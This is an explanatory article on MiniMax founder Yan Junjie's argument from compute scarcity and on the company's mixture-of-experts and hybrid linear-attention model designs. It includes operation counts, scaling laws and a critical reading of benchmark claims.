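# Yan Junjie's bets on mixture-of-experts and linear attention at MiniMax

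## Yan Junjie, MiniMax and the shortage of computing power

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰, born 1989) is the founder, chairman and chief executive of MiniMax, a Shanghai company that develops large AI models for text, video and audio. He has twice rebuilt its main language model around a design meant to get more out of each chip. The abab6 model of early 2024 used mixture-of-experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, replaced most of the usual attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another, with linear attention, which needs less computation. MiniMax still uses mixture-of-experts but gave up linear attention in late 2025. Both redesigns rest on a general argument about computing power ("compute") and how little of it Chinese companies have.

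Yan comes from a small county in Henan province. He earned a mathematics degree and then, in 2015, a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Tech Buzz China's short profile *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026), he joined the computer-vision company SenseTime that year and rose to vice-president and chief technology officer of its smart-cities business, where he led more than 700 people. He left in late 2021, and MiniMax registered in Shanghai that December. According to the newsletter Turing Post, he left because SenseTime's vision models were turning into projects and maintenance work, and general intelligence was not part of the company's plan. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and its shares closed the first day at HK$345, up 109%.

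### Where the belief in scaling comes from

Yan dates his belief in scaling to a summer internship at the search company Baidu in 2014. According to Turing Post, he worked there on speech recognition, had access to a cluster of graphics chips (GPUs) for the first time, and noticed that accuracy rose smoothly and predictably as data and compute grew. He later told the interviewer Luo Yonghao that the scaling law dated from "around 2014 when we were doing speech recognition", and that the Chinese company where it emerged then failed to build on it.

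Yan's accounts of his work at Baidu do not quite match. In November 2026 he gave his first English-language podcast interview, to *Invest in Progress*, the podcast of Scottish Mortgage, a British investment trust that owns MiniMax shares. *MiniMax怎样实现AGI？*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that he described the Baidu work there as image classification and object detection, at times using a third of the company's GPUs. The "we" in his earlier remark may have meant Baidu rather than his own project. The difference matters little, since the lesson he drew is the same either way.

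A scaling law, in its simplest form, relates a model's error L to the compute C that went into training it:

L = a · C^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion, about 11% if b is 0.05, a value picked for illustration. This improvement requires more chips and more data, but no new ideas.

### The argument from scarcity

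Put together, what Yan has said in interviews and speeches amounts to this:

1. Simple methods keep improving as data and compute grow.
2. Chinese companies have far less money than the leading American ones, and fewer good chips.
3. They therefore cannot catch up by doing the same thing on a larger scale, and have to get more intelligence from each unit of compute through new methods.

In December 2025 he said that the leading American companies spend 50 to 100 times as much for a lead of perhaps 5%. That same month he told Lawrence Burns, the Scottish Mortgage manager who later interviewed him on the podcast, that the best Chinese models had about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. The ratios differ so much presumably because the first compares what whole companies spend and the second compares what a model costs, but the figures are too imprecise to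 be sure.

Outside estimates also put the United States ahead. The journalist 汤 (2026), in *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts American private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion. David Cheng, an investor at the venture firm DCM who toured Chinese laboratories in 2026, heard that the United States has more than ten times as much effective compute as all Chinese laboratories combined, according to 虎嗅网's *美国投资人走进中国AI* (2026).

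The 5% figure is less reliable. Stanford reports a similar gap, 2.7%, based on scores from Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. But only the differences between scores are meaningful on this kind of scale, and adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing how the models compare. By the usual formula, the 39-point gap is a small lead, meaning that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

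A small lead also doesn't prove Chinese efficiency, though people usually read these numbers that way. The scaling law predicts a small lead even if both companies use exactly the same methods. With b = 0.05 again, a company that uses fifty times the compute ends up with an error only 18% lower. To show that the company with less compute has better methods, one would have to compare models at equal compute.

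Yan has become more careful. On the November 2026 podcast he offered no new percentage and said that the last 5% may be harder than the first 95%, which fits the curve, since each further step takes several times as much compute as the one before. He thought the two countries' models had improved at about the same pace over three years. He had been more hopeful in his keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, which MiniMax (2025) published as a transcript, saying that the gap between companies with massive compute and those with less was narrowing. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited several Chinese laboratories in April 2026, predicts in 虎嗅网's *美国AI研究员的中国之旅* (2026) that the recognised American lead will instead grow over the following twelve months, to between six and nine months or even a year.

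### Money and chips at MiniMax

MiniMax's accounts confirm the shortage of money, at least by the standards of its rivals. In its listing document, MiniMax reported revenue of $30.5 million for 2024. It spent $189 million on research and development that year, about six times as much, and lost $465 million. Operating expenses had grown twentyfold in two years, mainly because of the outside cloud services it uses to train its models. The Hong Kong offering was expected to raise about $490 million net. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reports that around 90% of this would go to research and development.

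Business has since picked up, with revenue reaching $116.6 million in the first half of 2026. The adjusted net loss was $293 million. In June the company was preparing a second listing on the mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). But the share price fell from a high of HK$1,330 to HK$156 by early November, less than half its first-day close.

Chips are a separate constraint that money alone does not remove. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI processors and chip-making technology to China since October 2022, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips. MiniMax rents its training capacity, so the rules probably affect it mostly by limiting what its cloud suppliers can buy. Lambert found that most of the Chinese teams he met train on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's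 only for inference (running a finished model). Yan has responded by designing models from the start to run acceptably on different chips.

### What scarcity leaves open

If the argument is sound, it explains why a company like MiniMax looks for efficiency but gives little indication of where to look. Yan names model architecture, infrastructure and optimisation in 网易's *MiniMax创始人罕见公开访谈* (2026). Other Chinese companies under the same pressure have made different choices. DeepSeek used mixture-of-experts to cut the calculation for each piece of text, while Zhipu tried combining linear attention with sparse attention, which looks only at selected parts of the earlier text. Yan counts this variety as a strength of the Chinese field.

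Yan's own company does not fit the theory well. MiniMax has about 500 employees and has worked on text, images, video, music and speech more or less from the beginning. A firm that wanted only to economise would be unlikely to do that, and Yan concedes that early progress might have been faster with a single medium. He says the company worked on several because nobody knew what form the models would finally take, and because several media supply richer data.

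Scarce computing power also makes it riskier to try a new design. In the 2025 keynote, Yan said that much of the industry's compute now goes into research and exploration rather than into any single model, and that good experiment design and good ideas can make up for a smaller supply. But Cheng heard in China that laboratories there can't spare the compute for exploratory training runs that may fail, so they put their effort into engineering and post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial training. Lambert also thought that limited compute left Chinese teams less room to experiment with architectures. Both accounts can be true, since careful design helps a laboratory learn more from each experiment, but a failed large run still uses just as much compute. If so, circumstances like MiniMax's discourage a company from committing its main model to an untested architecture.

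American laboratories can also adopt a more efficient method that MiniMax publishes and apply it with many times as much computing power. Efficiency closes the gap only while those laboratories are slow to copy the method or have less use for the savings.

Yan's reply, of sorts, is that the benefits of cheap inference compound. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the results, consists largely of running the model. So does producing synthetic training data. A company that halves its inference cost can run twice as much of this practice for the same money. Burns compares it to a golfer who pays less for practice balls. He is hardly neutral, since Scottish Mortgage put about £20 million into the listing and has since taken out about £40 million while keeping shares worth another £20 million, according to 钛媒体's *下跌周期中的MinMax*. Still, the mechanism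 is plausible, and it explains why Yan talks far more about inference cost than training cost.

### Where a model spends its compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. Serving users takes about two per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. A training run happens once, but serving continues as long as people use the model, and it uses more computation in total than training did once the model has processed about three times as many tokens for users as the training text contained. Yan noted in 2025 that a chatbot conversation used to take a few thousand tokens, while a single job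 for an AI agent can take millions.

The model represents each token as a list of d numbers and passes it through a stack of transformer layers, often several dozen. Each layer does two things.

An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens. It multiplies each token's numbers by matrices of parameters to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query q with the key k of every earlier token to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The weight on earlier token j is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in q. This is called full attention. Because it compares every token with all the earlier ones, the total computation grows with the square of the text's length.

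The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. It is usually a pair of large matrices, and in a standard layer it holds about two thirds of the parameters.

One can count the operations. For a token with n tokens before it, a standard layer needs about 16d² operations in the feed-forward part, 8d² for attention's own matrices and 4nd for the comparisons with earlier tokens and the weighted sum. Only the last term depends on the length of the text. For a model with d = 8,000 the shares come out like this:

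| Earlier tokens | Feed-forward | Attention's matrices | Comparisons and weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 62% | 31% | 8% |
| 48,000 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 2% | 95% |

At the length of an ordinary chat, the feed-forward part is the obvious place to save computation, and mixture-of-experts reduces the work there. When the model is given a large set of documents, nearly all the work lies in comparisons between tokens, which linear attention does away with. Which saving matters more depends on the length of the texts customers send.

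The model needs memory as well as arithmetic. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens at every step, it stores them in a KV cache and rereads them for each new token. With d = 8,000, 80 layers and two bytes per number, a design that does nothing to shrink the cache needs about 2.6 megabytes per token, or 256 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Developers compete to shrink the cache, and 钛媒体 reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash needs a quarter of the HBM its predecessor did to store it. But under full attention the cache still grows with every token, and the processor often sits idle waiting for data from memory. Mixture-of-experts does not stop the cache from growing, whereas linear attention replaces it with a summary of fixed size.

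## abab6 and the bet on mixture-of-experts

In a short chat, most of a model's computation happens in the feed-forward part of each layer, and MiniMax tried to reduce that part first. Its January 2024 model, abab6, used mixture-of-experts (MoE), which replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The technical report *MiniMax-01* (2025) described the company's version of MoE in detail a year later.

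### How the router works

In MiniMax-Text-01, the text model from that report, every layer has 32 experts and each token uses two.

1. A small matrix of parameters, the router, turns the token's numbers into one score for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the two highest scores and ignores the other 30 experts.
3. A softmax turns the two scores into weights that add up to one. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
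4. The two chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in those proportions.

Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. The router learns along with the rest of the model, and this is where training tends to go wrong. An expert that happens to get more tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it still more, until a few experts do nearly all the work. MiniMax ran into this problem, known as routing collapse, when it scaled up. Its main remedy is a penalty during training, adapted from Google's GShard system:

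L = α · (1/E) · Σ fᵢ·mᵢ

Here E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, mᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is the weight of the penalty. With 32 experts, the sum is 1/32 if tokens are spread evenly and 1 if one expert receives them all.

MiniMax also caps how many tokens an expert may take at once, and tokens beyond the cap skip that expert. Each group of chips handles only a small batch at a time, so experts in one group can overflow while those in another have spare capacity. MiniMax therefore made the groups exchange token counts before sending any tokens, so that fewer would be dropped.

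The experts sit on different chips, so in every layer a chip must send each token's numbers to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then receive the results. MiniMax-Text-01 has 80 layers and represents a token as 6,144 numbers. At two bytes per number, a single pass creates nearly 4 megabytes of traffic per token if both experts are always on other chips. MiniMax hid part of the delay by computing on one group of tokens while another was in transit. Together with related changes, this halved the communication overhead of the MoE layers.

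### What it saves, and what it doesn't

MiniMax-Text-01 has 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. At about two operations per active parameter, processing a token takes about 92 billion operations. A dense model of the same size would need about 912 billion, so MoE cuts the computation to about a tenth. These figures exclude the comparisons between tokens.

Each token uses two of the 32 experts, but the active share of the parameters is more than a sixteenth because the rest of the model runs for every token. The total and active counts differ by 410.1 billion parameters, which belong to the 30 unused experts, so each expert has about 13.7 billion across all the layers. The two experts in use account for 27.3 billion of the active parameters. The other 18.6 billion, mostly attention, are always in use.

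A model that costs a tenth as much to run should also be better than a dense model with the same running cost. MiniMax compared a dense model of 7 billion parameters with an MoE model of 24 billion, 2 billion of them active. At equal training compute, the MoE model did clearly better on five tests of common sense and factual knowledge. DeepSeek's first MoE model, with 16 billion parameters, had already performed about as well as the company's dense 7-billion-parameter model using roughly 40% of the computation.

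These comparisons hold computation equal but not memory, and MiniMax's 24-billion-parameter model needs more than three times as much memory as the dense one. The model might use any of its experts for the next token, so all of them have to stay loaded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, which uses as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. MiniMax wanted MiniMax-Text-01 to run on one machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips, so it limited the model to 500 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the final model takes up 456 of the machine's 640 gigabytes.

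The saving also depends on how many people use the model at once. For a single user, a layer reads just two experts from memory per token. With 50 users, their tokens will together use about 31 of the 32 experts if the router spreads them evenly. The chips then read almost the whole model, but each expert processes only about three tokens, while a dense network would process all 50. An MoE model therefore needs far more simultaneous users than a dense one to keep its chips busy, and a company with popular consumer apps can attract them more easily.

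### Most of a year's compute

Turing Post dates MiniMax's first attempts at MoE to between late 2021 and early 2023, before the company focused on products. Training was unstable, routing was inefficient, and the cost of running the models outweighed the gains. The team scrapped the work and started again several times before it had something usable in late 2023.

KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025), adapted from an article by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that MiniMax devoted over 80% of its compute to mixture-of-experts in 2023 and said it had no fallback. Both claims appeared after the bet had paid off, when a company has little reason to mention any alternatives it kept open, so "no fallback" is probably best read as a description of the mood at MiniMax.

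MiniMax released abab6 on 16 January 2024 with a context window of 32,000 tokens, according to *Abab 6* in the model catalogue LLMReference. It released abab6.5 on 17 April. According to MiniMax's *The General Large Language Model abab6.5 Series* (2024), that model had a trillion parameters and a context window of 200,000 tokens. A more efficient version, abab6.5s, could process nearly 30,000 words in a second. MiniMax advertised "significant cost advantages" but didn't give prices or the number of active parameters. It also said that abab6.5 came close to leading American models on selected benchmarks at much lower inference cost. Turing Post notes that nobody independently audited this comparison.

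### Training, service and chips

People give three reasons for the bet, often together: cheaper training, cheaper and faster service to users, and the shortage of chips. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

*大模型“上海队”进入丰产阶段* (2025), a *People's Daily* (人民日报) report on Shanghai's AI companies, gives saving computation as the motive for MiniMax's bet on mixture-of-experts (MoE). MiniMax's comparison with a dense model does show that a successful MoE training run uses little compute for what it produces. But the failed runs used compute too, and counting those, MiniMax may well have needed less compute to get one good model by January 2024 if it had trained a dense one.

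The cost of serving users is a more convincing reason. In Turing Post's account, dense models became too expensive under a sustained load of users. MiniMax's *3 billion interactions*, from its partner day in August 2024, reports 3 billion interactions a day. Sun (2024), in *MiniMax Unveils Its First AI HD Video Generation Model*, reports more than 3 trillion tokens of text a day. (MiniMax's English page says 300 trillion, but that would mean 100,000 tokens per interaction.) If one model trained on ten trillion tokens handled all this traffic, then after ten days serving it would have used more computation than training it.

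Yan's own remarks also point towards service. He told reporters at the partner day that, with similar algorithms, "the faster model will always benefit more from data growth", though he was speaking of speed in general, not MoE specifically. In January 2026 he told the *Global Times* that MiniMax concentrates on making inference more efficient, mentioning M2's 10 billion active parameters and its price, one-tenth that of top competing models. MiniMax was losing money, so the price alone doesn't show that the cost is equally low.

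The chip shortage was a general reason to economise, but a weaker reason to choose MoE in particular. In the same interview, Yan said that he did not see compute as a bottleneck, because innovation could get around it. Export controls even made MoE harder to train in one respect, because MoE depends heavily on bandwidth between chips, and the H800, which Nvidia made for China, has less than half the H100's. MiniMax had between 1,500 and 2,500 H800s for MiniMax-01. For inference, the restrictions favoured MoE, because the H20, a later chip for China, has more memory than the H100 but only about a seventh of its computing power. MiniMax tuned its models to run on the H20, but it had committed to MoE before Nvidia began delivering that chip.

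### "China's first"

At least two Chinese MoE models preceded abab6, so MiniMax's claim that it was the first MoE language model in China is wrong if taken literally. EqualOcean's *Alibaba Led the Financing of Large Model Startup MiniMax* (2024) repeated the claim. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, an MoE model with 1.75 trillion parameters, in June 2021. Huawei followed in March 2023 with PanGu-Σ, a language model of about a trillion parameters that also routes tokens to experts.

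The claim might still hold for start-ups, or for models sold commercially, but the margin is tiny at best. DeepSeek published its first MoE model on 11 January 2024, five days before abab6's listed release date. The timeline in ZOMI's lecture slides, *大模型遇上 MOE*, lists two more Chinese models in March, Step-2 from the start-up StepFun and Qwen1.5-MoE from Alibaba. A later KrASIA article, *MiniMax finds its “aha moment”*, says only that MiniMax was one of the first in China to adopt the method, which seems about right.

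MoE was still an unpopular choice in the second half of 2023, when most of MiniMax's Chinese competitors firmly believed in dense models, according to 人民日报. The article was written in 2025 and praises MiniMax for going its own way, and the release dates suggest that the belief was less widespread than it reports. A large model takes months to prepare and train, so laboratories that released MoE models in January or March 2024 had almost certainly begun before abab6 came out and weren't copying it.

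They could all draw on the same research, since Google researchers had published the main techniques between 2017 and 2022. In June 2023 the American programmer George Hotz said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Mistral released its MoE model Mixtral that December. If Turing Post's dates are right, MiniMax was working on MoE before Hotz spoke, and it continued through failures that might have put off a more cautious company. Because the method was available to anyone, Yan's judgement shows more in how much compute he committed to it than in his choice of it.

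MoE has since become the usual design for large open models. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, uses 32 billion of its trillion, according to its Hugging Face page. By May 2026, using MoE no longer made a MiniMax model stand out. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes M2's basic layout as one that numerous leading models share. The article also quotes Adina Yakup of Hugging Face praising MiniMax's "really solid work on MoE efficiency".

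### Smaller experts, smaller active share

MiniMax has kept MoE in its main language models ever since, but later switched to many small experts. M2, from late 2025, has 256 per layer and uses eight for each token. The idea of many small experts came from a rival, DeepSeek, in its model of January 2024.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports a test of expert size. MiniMax trained two models on 500 billion tokens each, both with 17.8 billion total parameters and 2 billion active. The models differed only in how their experts were divided.

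| Test | 32 experts, 2 used | 128 experts, 8 used |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.6 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| KorBench (reasoning) | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 27.4 | 27.8 |

MiniMax's explanation is that small experts allow more varied combinations. There are 496 ways to choose two experts from 32, and about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight from 128. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka concludes that smaller experts can help at a fixed compute budget, though how much depends on the task. This may be slightly generous, since only the MATH result looks solid. The gain on HumanEval amounts to about five more correct answers out of 164, and three of the other differences are under one point.

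*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) reports a similar test on two small models. One performed best using 16 of 256 experts, and the other using eight of 128. Splitting the experts further made both models slightly worse. Neither test included M2's combination of eight out of 256.

M2's router also scores each expert independently, using a sigmoid function, so several can score highly at once. With softmax, a higher weight for one expert means a lower weight for another. M2 also learns an adjustment to each expert's score that helps spread the load, which let MiniMax greatly reduce the balancing penalty.

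The share of the model that each token uses has changed more over time. An early MoE model that MiniMax used to grade training text, and did not name, had 60 billion parameters, of which 5 billion, or about 8%, were active. M1, a reasoning model built on MiniMax-Text-01, has the same parameter counts as that model (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *MiniMax-M1*). MiniMax gives approximate figures for M3 on the model's download page.

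| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01, M1 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 10.1% |
| M2 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 4.3% |
| M3 | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% |

M3 is nearly as large as MiniMax-Text-01 but needs only about half as much computation per token, again not counting the comparisons between tokens. It needs almost as much memory, however. At one byte per parameter, M3 would take up about 428 of the 640 gigabytes on the eight-chip machine that MiniMax designed the older model for.

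## MiniMax-01 and the bet on linear attention

After adopting mixture-of-experts (MoE), MiniMax turned to the comparisons between tokens, which account for most of the computation on long texts. At its partner day in August 2024, where Yan gave the keynote, the company presented MoE combined with linear attention as its next generation of technology and promised to release abab 7, a multimodal model using both, within weeks. MiniMax published the full design on 15 January 2025 with MiniMax-01, its first models with parameters that anyone could download.

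### Changing the order of multiplication

An attention layer runs several heads side by side, each making its own comparisons. MiniMax-Text-01 has 64 heads per layer. For one head, stack the queries, keys and values of n tokens into three matrices Q, K and V, each with n rows and d columns. Here d is the number of dimensions per head, 128 in this model. Full attention computes

O = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

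QKᵀ is an n × n table of scores. Computing it takes n²d multiplications, and multiplying it by V takes another n²d. The softmax works on complete rows of scores, so the model has to compute the table before multiplying by V.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. That leaves a plain product of three matrices, in which the order of multiplication makes no difference to the result:

(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

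KᵀV has only d × d entries. Computing it takes nd² multiplications, and so does multiplying Q by it. The number of multiplications falls by a factor of n/d, which is about 780 for a text of 100,000 tokens. MiniMax's version then rescales the output to keep the numbers in a workable range.

There is a catch. A language model may use only earlier tokens, and full attention ensures this by blanking out part of the table. Linear attention has no table, so it has to build up the product one token at a time:

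Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ
oₜᵀ = qₜᵀSₜ

S is the state, a running summary of everything so far. Each step has to wait for the one before, but GPUs are fast only when they do many things at once. *MiniMax-01* gives this as the likely reason none of the leading open models had adopted linear attention, although researchers had proposed it in 2016.

Lightning attention, which members of MiniMax's team had published earlier, gets around the problem by cutting the text into blocks of B tokens. For each block, it does the following:

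1. Within the block, it multiplies in the ordinary order, with a small B × B table that it can mask.
2. For all the text before the block, it multiplies the block's queries by the state S.
3. It adds the two results together.
4. It adds the block's own KᵀV to the state and moves on.

The total amount of computation is proportional to nd² + nBd, which still grows in proportion to n because B is fixed. With blocks of, say, 256 tokens, a 100,000-token text needs 391 sequential steps instead of 100,000. The chip also processes each block in its small, fast on-chip memory, which reduces transfers to and from HBM.

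### Why every eighth layer keeps full attention

Leaving out the softmax makes it harder for attention to pick out a single detail. Suppose one earlier token matches the query with a score of 15, while 100,000 others score 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, so the matching token gets 92% of the weight. If the weights are proportional to the scores, it gets 0.015%.

The state in each lightning layer of MiniMax-Text-01 is also small. It holds about a million numbers, as many as the KV cache of one of the model's full attention layers holds after 512 tokens. After a million tokens, that cache would hold about 2,000 times as many numbers as the state. Lightning attention gradually reduces the weight of older text, and Chen and colleagues explain that this makes the earlier layers focus more on nearby text.

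In MiniMax's tests, models that used only lightning attention did about as well as models with full attention on most tasks, but fell short on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find a sentence planted in a long, unrelated text. MiniMax concluded that linear attention alone was unsuitable for large language models. It therefore kept full attention, which can look up any earlier token exactly, in every eighth layer, so MiniMax-Text-01 has 70 lightning layers and ten full-attention layers.

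The paper goes further and argues that the hybrid should retrieve better than full attention because lightning attention's state has a larger capacity. This is not convincing, because for full attention the comparison includes only the running total kept while computing one output and omits the KV cache, which holds the information. If capacity in this sense determined retrieval, lightning attention alone should also have retrieved well.

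The ten full layers limit what the design can save. They still compare each token with every earlier one, so the comparisons fall to an eighth of what they were and then grow with the square of the length as before. For MiniMax-Text-01, at two operations per active parameter plus the attention work, the count per token comes out roughly like this:

| Earlier tokens | Full attention in all 80 layers | Hybrid | Saving |
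|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 102 billion | 93 billion | 1.1 times |
| 100,000 | 354 billion | 125 billion | 2.8 times |
| 1,000,000 | 2,713 billion | 420 billion | 6.5 times |
| 4,000,000 | 10,578 billion | 1,403 billion | 7.5 times |

The saving approaches but can't exceed a factor of eight. At a million tokens, comparisons in the ten full-attention layers account for 78% of the hybrid's computation. In its launch post, MiniMax (2025) described the model's efficiency on long inputs as "approaching linear complexity", which is generous at the lengths it was advertising. A truly linear design would use the same amount of computation per token at four million tokens as at one million, but the hybrid uses more than three times as much.

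KrASIA reported in early 2025 that MiniMax was developing an architecture without any full attention layers, to remove the limit on the context window. Given its own test results on retrieval, MiniMax would have needed a better form of linear attention to do this. The company's next main model, M2, instead went back to full attention in every layer.

### The case for long inputs

MiniMax wanted a context window about ten times as long as those of leading commercial models. It also wanted a million tokens to fit on the single eight-chip machine it had sized the model for, because splitting a model between machines adds communication delays. Linear attention makes the KV cache small enough to fit. The parameters leave about 184 gigabytes of the machine's memory free. Groups of eight heads share their keys and values, so at two bytes per number the hybrid's cache takes about 41 gigabytes for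 a million tokens. With full attention in all 80 layers, it would take about 328 gigabytes.

In its launch post, MiniMax gave AI agents as the main reason for wanting such long inputs. A single agent needs a lasting memory, and agents working together have to read a lot of one another's output. MiniMax also needed long inputs for its own uses, including questions about entire books and role-play over hundreds of turns, which matters to a company with a popular character-chat app.

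Price was part of the case too. MiniMax charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. In China the prices were ¥1 and ¥8, according to Pandaily's *MiniMax Unveils Open-Source AI Models Featuring Lightning Attention for Ultra-Long Contexts*. A flat price per token is risky for a company that invites very long inputs. By the count above, the millionth token takes 4.5 times as much computation as the four-thousandth in the hybrid, and would take more than 26 times as much with full attention throughout. The architecture therefore makes the price easier to sustain, although the price alone is not enough to tell whether MiniMax made money.

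Yan's own explanation was more general. Turing Post quotes him as saying that when computing power is short, "you try to make scaling laws work several times faster." In a January 2025 interview quoted by KrASIA, he said the past year's two most gratifying technical achievements were in multimodal work and in infrastructure and more efficient computation. He also said that a technology brand was essential because technical progress drives the industry more than anything else. Openly releasing an unusual architecture with a 68-page paper was a good way to build such a brand, though Yan did not give that as a reason for choosing linear attention.

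Sparse and linear attention both lose information, but in different ways. Sparse attention skips most of the earlier tokens but can read the ones it selects exactly, whereas linear attention takes in every token and blurs them together. One reported reason for preferring linear attention is that only sparse attention loses information. This is wrong as a general claim, and MiniMax's paper contradicts it by explaining why linear models struggle to retain what they have read.

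The paper does contain a test whose results favour linear attention over sliding-window attention, a simple form of sparse attention. In a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent few hundred tokens. MiniMax built hybrid models of each kind, with full attention in every eighth layer, and limited the windows to 1,024 tokens so that both kinds would train at about the same speed.

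| Needle-in-a-haystack score | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 256 tokens | 46.8 | 40.9 |
| Window of 512 tokens | 25.7 | 57.9 |
| Window of 1,024 tokens | 53.9 | 41.6 |
| Lightning attention | 95.7 | 98.0 |

The window scores vary with no clear pattern, so the individual numbers are noisy, but the gap to lightning attention is far too large to be noise. However, a sliding window is a crude method that chooses tokens only by their position, and the result doesn't apply to sparse attention that chooses them by relevance. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of sparse attention that MiniMax itself adopted in 2026.

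### What the experiments measured

Before committing to the design, MiniMax trained models with full, lightning and hybrid attention at six sizes, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model saw up to 300 billion tokens, with a context of 8,192. MiniMax then fitted a scaling law to each design, with the training loss L as the measure of error:

| Design | Fitted law |
|---|---|
| Full attention | L = 3.7087 · C^(−0.0798) |
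| Lightning attention | L = 3.5391 · C^(−0.0768) |
| Hybrid | L = 3.4797 · C^(−0.0763) |

At C = 1, in the paper's units, the hybrid's loss is 6% lower than full attention's. But full attention has the larger exponent, so the gap shrinks by a little under one percentage point with each tenfold increase in compute and would close after about eight such increases. Small errors in the exponents would change that estimate a lot. MiniMax also used one fixed learning-rate schedule for all the runs because it was short of compute, and that schedule may not have suited the three designs equally.

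A bigger problem is that these loss curves don't show poor retrieval, the weakness that matters most. Lightning attention alone also beats full attention here, though MiniMax had just rejected it for poor retrieval. Loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on recalling one detail from far back.

A later test used MoE models with 28 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens. Replacing full attention with lightning attention in seven of every eight layers improved scores on six of eight benchmarks. The largest gain was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 28.2 to 32.2. The hybrid was slightly worse on Chinese general knowledge and school mathematics. Both models did poorly on competition mathematics, scoring 4.6 and 6.8, so the test could hardly show whether the hybrid design would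 limit a stronger model's reasoning. The models were also about a sixteenth the size of MiniMax-Text-01.

MiniMax trained the finished model on inputs of up to a million tokens, and it scored 100% on the plain needle-in-a-haystack test even at four million. On RULER, a broader set of long-context tests, MiniMax reported that the model's performance fell less with length than its competitors' did, and that it was clearly ahead beyond 200,000 tokens. KrASIA reports that the model came third on LongBench v2, which asks questions about long documents, behind human readers and OpenAI's o1-preview.

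The needle test is the weakest of these results, despite its perfect score. The model only has to find one planted sentence, without combining facts from different places, and the ten full attention layers are there to do this kind of exact lookup. The company's claim of a context 20 to 32 times as long as its competitors' also uses the four-million figure. The million-token context used in training is still five to eight times as long as those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

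### M1 and the half-million-dollar figure

M1, released in June 2025, works through a problem in writing before it answers. It can write up to 80,000 tokens at a time, so reducing the computation needed for long texts is useful even when the question is short. Chen and colleagues calculate that M1 needs less than half as much computation as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to generate 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as much to generate 100,000.

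These are theoretical counts of operations, not measurements of time or money, and the speed of generating text often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The counts also don't account for one model needing more tokens than the other to solve the same problem. Only part of the difference comes from linear attention. At the 100,000th token, by the count above, the hybrid needs about 35% as much computation as the same model with full attention throughout, so R1 must differ from M1 in other ways that increase its computation at this length. In short texts, R1 needs less computation than M1 because it has 37 billion active parameters to M1's 45.9 billion.

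Reinforcement learning for M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, at a rental cost that MiniMax put at $534,700, or about $2.07 per GPU-hour. This fits Yan's argument that making inference cheaper also makes training cheaper. But MiniMax also used a new training algorithm, CISPO, which limits how much weight any one token gets in an update instead of dropping the tokens with the largest changes. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched a leading alternative, DAPO, in half as many steps. Nobody has established how much of the low cost comes from CISPO and how much from linear attention.

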